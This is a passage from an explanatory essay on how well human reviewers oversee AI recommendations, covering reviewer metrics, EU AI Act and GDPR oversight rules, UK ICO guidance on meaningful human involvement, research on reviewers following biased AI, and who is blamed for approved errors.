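The share of objections that prove right shows whether objections are worth following up. Measuring it takes fairly little work, because an expert judges only the refused items. But it leaves out everything the reviewer accepted. A reviewer who objects only once a month, to an obvious mistake, scores 100%. The share also falls as the AI improves, even if the reviewer works just as well. A manager might then conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

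Errors found later are real errors that reviewers missed, and their consequences show which ones matter most. But the organisation has to wait for them to surface, and some never do. The number found also depends on how hard people look, like the revert rate in He and colleagues' study. If a company loses the staff who investigate complaints, it will find fewer errors and its reviewers will seem to improve.

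The organisation can use these quicker measures to decide where to apply the more laborious ones. If one reviewer's decision times suddenly halve, for example, it can send more of that person's approvals for a second review. It should still choose some approvals at random from the whole team, or it will miss careless reviewers whose decision times are normal.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. These include many systems for recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not the telephone company's model for predicting cancellations. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

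Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and reviewers who are aware of a bias can still be influenced by it. Skitka's training, for example, reduced students' errors of commission but not their errors of omission.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each person independently catches 50% of false matches, the pair catches 75%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same ones.

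These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the problems with the original timetable partly to delays in preparing technical standards. It also no longer requires companies to ensure that staff understand AI, only to take measures to support them in learning about it.

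Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. With some exceptions, people have the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule can still cover a decision when a person merely passes the automated result along. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

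The UK now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains this definition in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*. The law on police use of data has the same test, and under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. In another chapter, *What is ADM*, the ICO gives the example of an insurance premium based on a risk score, which is an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved in setting the premium.

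Under this definition, an organisation that can claim meaningful human involvement avoids the extra safeguards for automated decisions, so it has a reason to overstate what its reviewers do. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many of them had described their tools as support for human decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions inconsistent use of meaningful human involvement.

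A job title or an approval log is weak evidence that reviewers are checking. Results from planted errors are stronger evidence, because they show whether reviewers recognise and reject wrong recommendations.

### Do oversight rules protect people?

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human overseers in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some professionals received recommendations from an AI that discriminated by gender, while others used one programmed to be fair.

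The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. An organisation could not have told from their approval rates which AI was biased. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased, but still reflected the professionals' own prejudices. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The participants may not have been careless. Discrimination is often a pattern across many decisions, and each recommendation can look reasonable even to a careful reviewer who sees only a few. An organisation therefore has to look for such patterns in its overall results.

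*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green argues that the policies can then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

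Others accept much of Green's evidence but want to repair human oversight. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if overseers have enough power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Laux recommends in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treating overseers as fallible and designing institutions to check them too.

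The evidence on review supports part of each position. Review can work well, as it did when transcriptionists corrected dictated medical notes, but most reviewers of AI work did much worse. A rule that only requires a reviewer therefore cannot guarantee much protection. Under Green's demand for evidence, organisations would have to test their reviewers before relying on them. But even if reviewers caught a high proportion of errors, that would not settle whether an agency should use an algorithm to decide, for example, who loses a welfare benefit.

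### Who is blamed for an approved error

When an approved error causes harm, the reviewer's name is often the easiest one to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for complying with the rules, regardless of who clicked "Approve". The reviewer's conduct can still matter. Whether the overseer of a high-risk system followed the provider's instructions will count, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

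Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists. A developer who turns off every safeguard and approves a deletion without reading it has a real choice, while a clerk with 400 cases a day, no access to the original records and a manager who questions every refusal has much less choice.

Planted errors can help to separate these cases. If a team catches 45% of planted errors under normal conditions, one member missing a real error is weak evidence of negligence, since their colleagues would probably have missed it too. The employer, however, knew that more than half of such errors would get through and left the step unchanged. If the rest of the team catches 90% and one person catches 5%, the case against that person is stronger, though they may have been given harder work or less training.

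Using the results mainly to punish reviewers would make the results less reliable. Reviewers could protect themselves by objecting to anything doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. They would also have a reason to warn each other about planted items.
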